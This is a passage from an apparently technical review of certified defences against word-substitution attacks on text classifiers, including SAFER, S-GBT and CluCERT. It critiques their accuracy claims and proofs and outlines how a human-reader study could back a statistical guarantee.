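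SAFER works with any model that accepts text and returns a label. With BERT, it reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB against an attacker who could change every word that had an allowed substitute. TextFooler reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, SAFER's certified accuracy with a CNN was only 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for Jia and colleagues' method.

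Certified accuracies from different papers are hard to compare. Ye and colleagues report 79.74% for Jia and colleagues' method on IMDB, while the original paper reports 74.2%. The two papers used different substitution rules and different samples of reviews, and a high score is easier to reach when fewer substitutes are allowed.

### Claims from 2025 and 2026

The newest result for word substitution comes from Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, who report a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for a CNN that sorts questions from Yahoo! Answers by topic. Their method limits how fast a model's output can change as the word vectors change, and how much that rate can itself vary. It bounds the total change in an output F by:

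|F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ Σ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

Here δⱼ is the change in the j-th number of the input, Mⱼ is the steepest slope in that direction anywhere in the input space, and Tⱼₖ limits the curvature. HotFlip's score is only an estimate because it uses the slope at one point, while Mⱼ covers the worst case. But if Mⱼ is the steepest slope anywhere between the two texts, the first sum is already a valid bound, and adding the second can only make it looser. Any benefit from the curvature term must come from its effect on training.

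Bouri and colleagues ran the PSO attack on 1,000 questions that the model had already answered correctly, and the model still answered 90.7% of them correctly. This figure is not certified accuracy in the sense used by Jia and colleagues, because a stronger attack could lower it. The model's accuracy without an attack was 63.3%, so it would be right under attack on about 57% of all questions.

The claimed improvement of 23.4 points over the previous best method is also doubtful. All the other defences in the comparison are less accurate under attack than without it, which suggests that their accuracy under attack may have been measured on all texts instead of only the correctly classified ones. If so, S-GBT's 57% should be compared with the previous method's 67.3%, which makes S-GBT about 10 points worse.

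Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, apply smoothing to a large language model, ChatGPT-3.5. Their method shortens the input to its most important words, hides some of these at random and fills the gaps with substitutes. It groups the resulting texts by their embeddings, keeps the largest group and takes a majority vote. The certificate states how many words an attacker could change without changing the answer:

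| Task | Average number of words |
|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 1.58 |
| News topics (AG-News) | 3.51 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 1.16 |

These numbers are small because any word that stays visible could affect the vote. Suppose the shortened text has 20 words and each random version keeps four. If the attacker changes one word, 20% of the versions will contain it, so the correct label needs a lead of more than 40 points. With two changed words it needs 74 points, and with three it would need more than 100, so no proof is possible.

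Wang and colleagues multiply the required lead by a "stability factor" γ between 0 and 1. If γ were 0.5, a unanimous vote in this example would certify changes to 16 of the 20 words instead of 2, ignoring sampling error. The size of the guarantee can therefore depend heavily on whether the chosen γ holds for every attack.

The proof also has a gap, so the published numbers are better read as estimates than as proofs. The proof assumes that if every changed word is hidden, the filled-in text will be the same as it would have been for the original. That is true when a model fills the gaps using only the visible words, but CluCERT uses synonyms of the hidden word, so changing that word can change what goes in the gap. The certificate also applies only to the shortened text, and an attacker could change which words are kept.

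Smoothing can therefore be applied to large language models, but these results are far from a reliable guarantee against synonym substitution. ChatGPT-3.5 is also an old model, and the certificates cover only tasks with a single answer to vote on, not long free-form replies.

### When a certificate proves a mistake

A certificate guarantees that a model's answer stays the same, which is only desirable if the correct answer does too. "Two" and "three" were among the closest word pairs in TextFooler's attacks on film reviews. Suppose a model correctly answers that "Two men are sitting" follows from "Exactly two men are sitting". If "three" is an allowed substitute for "two" in the sentence being judged, a certificate would guarantee that the model also accepts "Three men are sitting", which is false when exactly two men are sitting.

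Some of the examples Jia and colleagues publish contain substitutions that their rule allowed but few people would accept. "This beautiful movie" became "this handsome movie", "badly written" became "desperately written", and "I can't wait till this comes out" became "I couldn't wait unless this comes out". Most of these leave a review's sentiment clear, so a sentiment classifier should still give the same answer, but a translation system should give a different translation because the meaning has changed.

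Robustness to small steps can't hold everywhere, either. A chain of allowed neighbours connects "good" to "bad" in the counter-fitted space. If a model were certified on every version of "a good film" made by replacing "good" with a word from the chain, it would have to give "a good film" and "a bad film" the same label. A useful sentiment classifier must therefore fail certification on at least one of these versions, so some uncertified texts are a sign that the model still responds to meaning.

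### What a narrow certificate leaves out

A certificate over single-word substitutions doesn't cover a paraphrase that adds, removes or reorders words. "The film was poor" is a natural way to say "The film was not good", but it has fewer words, so neither Jia and colleagues' set nor SAFER's includes it.

Many ordinary synonyms are probably missing as well. SAFER requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, while the substitutes people chose in Mozes and colleagues' experiment averaged 0.53. The two studies processed their word vectors differently, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is large.

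A narrow set can also lead to the wrong kind of robustness. Jia and colleagues noticed that their model could get certificates by relying on words the attacker wasn't allowed to change, so they deleted every word outside the counter-fitted vocabulary from the film reviews before classifying them. This only partly solved the problem, because about half the words in that vocabulary had no allowed neighbours and couldn't change either.

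Li and colleagues object that most certified defences unrealistically assume the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will use, when an attacker can choose any list. The exception in their comparison is RanMASK, which hides words at random and limits only how many words the attacker changes. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes words at random and also needs no synonym list. Its accuracy against five common attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, was statistically comparable to that of an earlier defence, CERT-ED.

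Dropping the synonym list widens the set of allowed substitutions in one respect, because an attacker may replace a word with anything, including its opposite. A certificate for one changed word then requires the model to give "a good film" and "a bad film" the same label. One word can decide the correct label of a short text, so a model that can be certified this way on short texts probably fails to use important information.

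### What a guarantee about readers would need

No calculation on embeddings can prove that people won't notice a substitution, but an experiment could support a statistical guarantee. It would have to specify four things:

- **The readers.** The result applies to the population from which the researchers draw their participants. Hotel customers, content moderators and people who know that some texts are altered may notice different things.
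- **The task.** A result for suspiciousness, for example, doesn't carry over to detectability, meaning preservation or validity.
- **The sampling scheme.** Researchers need to draw both texts and readers at random from the populations they want to describe. Ten ratings of each of 100 texts are not equivalent to ratings of 1,000 different texts.
- **The error bound.** The result should give a maximum rate and a confidence level, such as "with 95% confidence, readers notice fewer than 5% of the altered texts".

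Suppose researchers draw 299 altered texts at random, show each to a different randomly chosen reader, and nobody notices a change. If the true rate of noticing were 1% or more, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so the researchers could say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% for that population of texts and readers.

Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study suspected 21% of unaltered texts, so a suspicion rate below 1% is unrealistic for that task. A better goal is to show that readers suspect altered texts hardly more often than originals. If the true rate were about 20% for both, researchers would need roughly 500 independent judgements of each kind of text to estimate the difference to within 5 percentage points.

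The texts should come from the attack, not from random pairs that score above the threshold, because the most damaging substitutions may be more noticeable than a typical pair with the same score. The attack can also select different words for a different victim model, so a result for one model may not hold for another at the same threshold.

Researchers would need a different experiment to find out whether a certified set is too narrow. They could ask people to rewrite texts in their own words, have other people confirm that the meaning is the same, and count how many rewrites fall inside the set. If only 10% did, a certified accuracy of 87% would be little evidence of how the model handles the other 90%.
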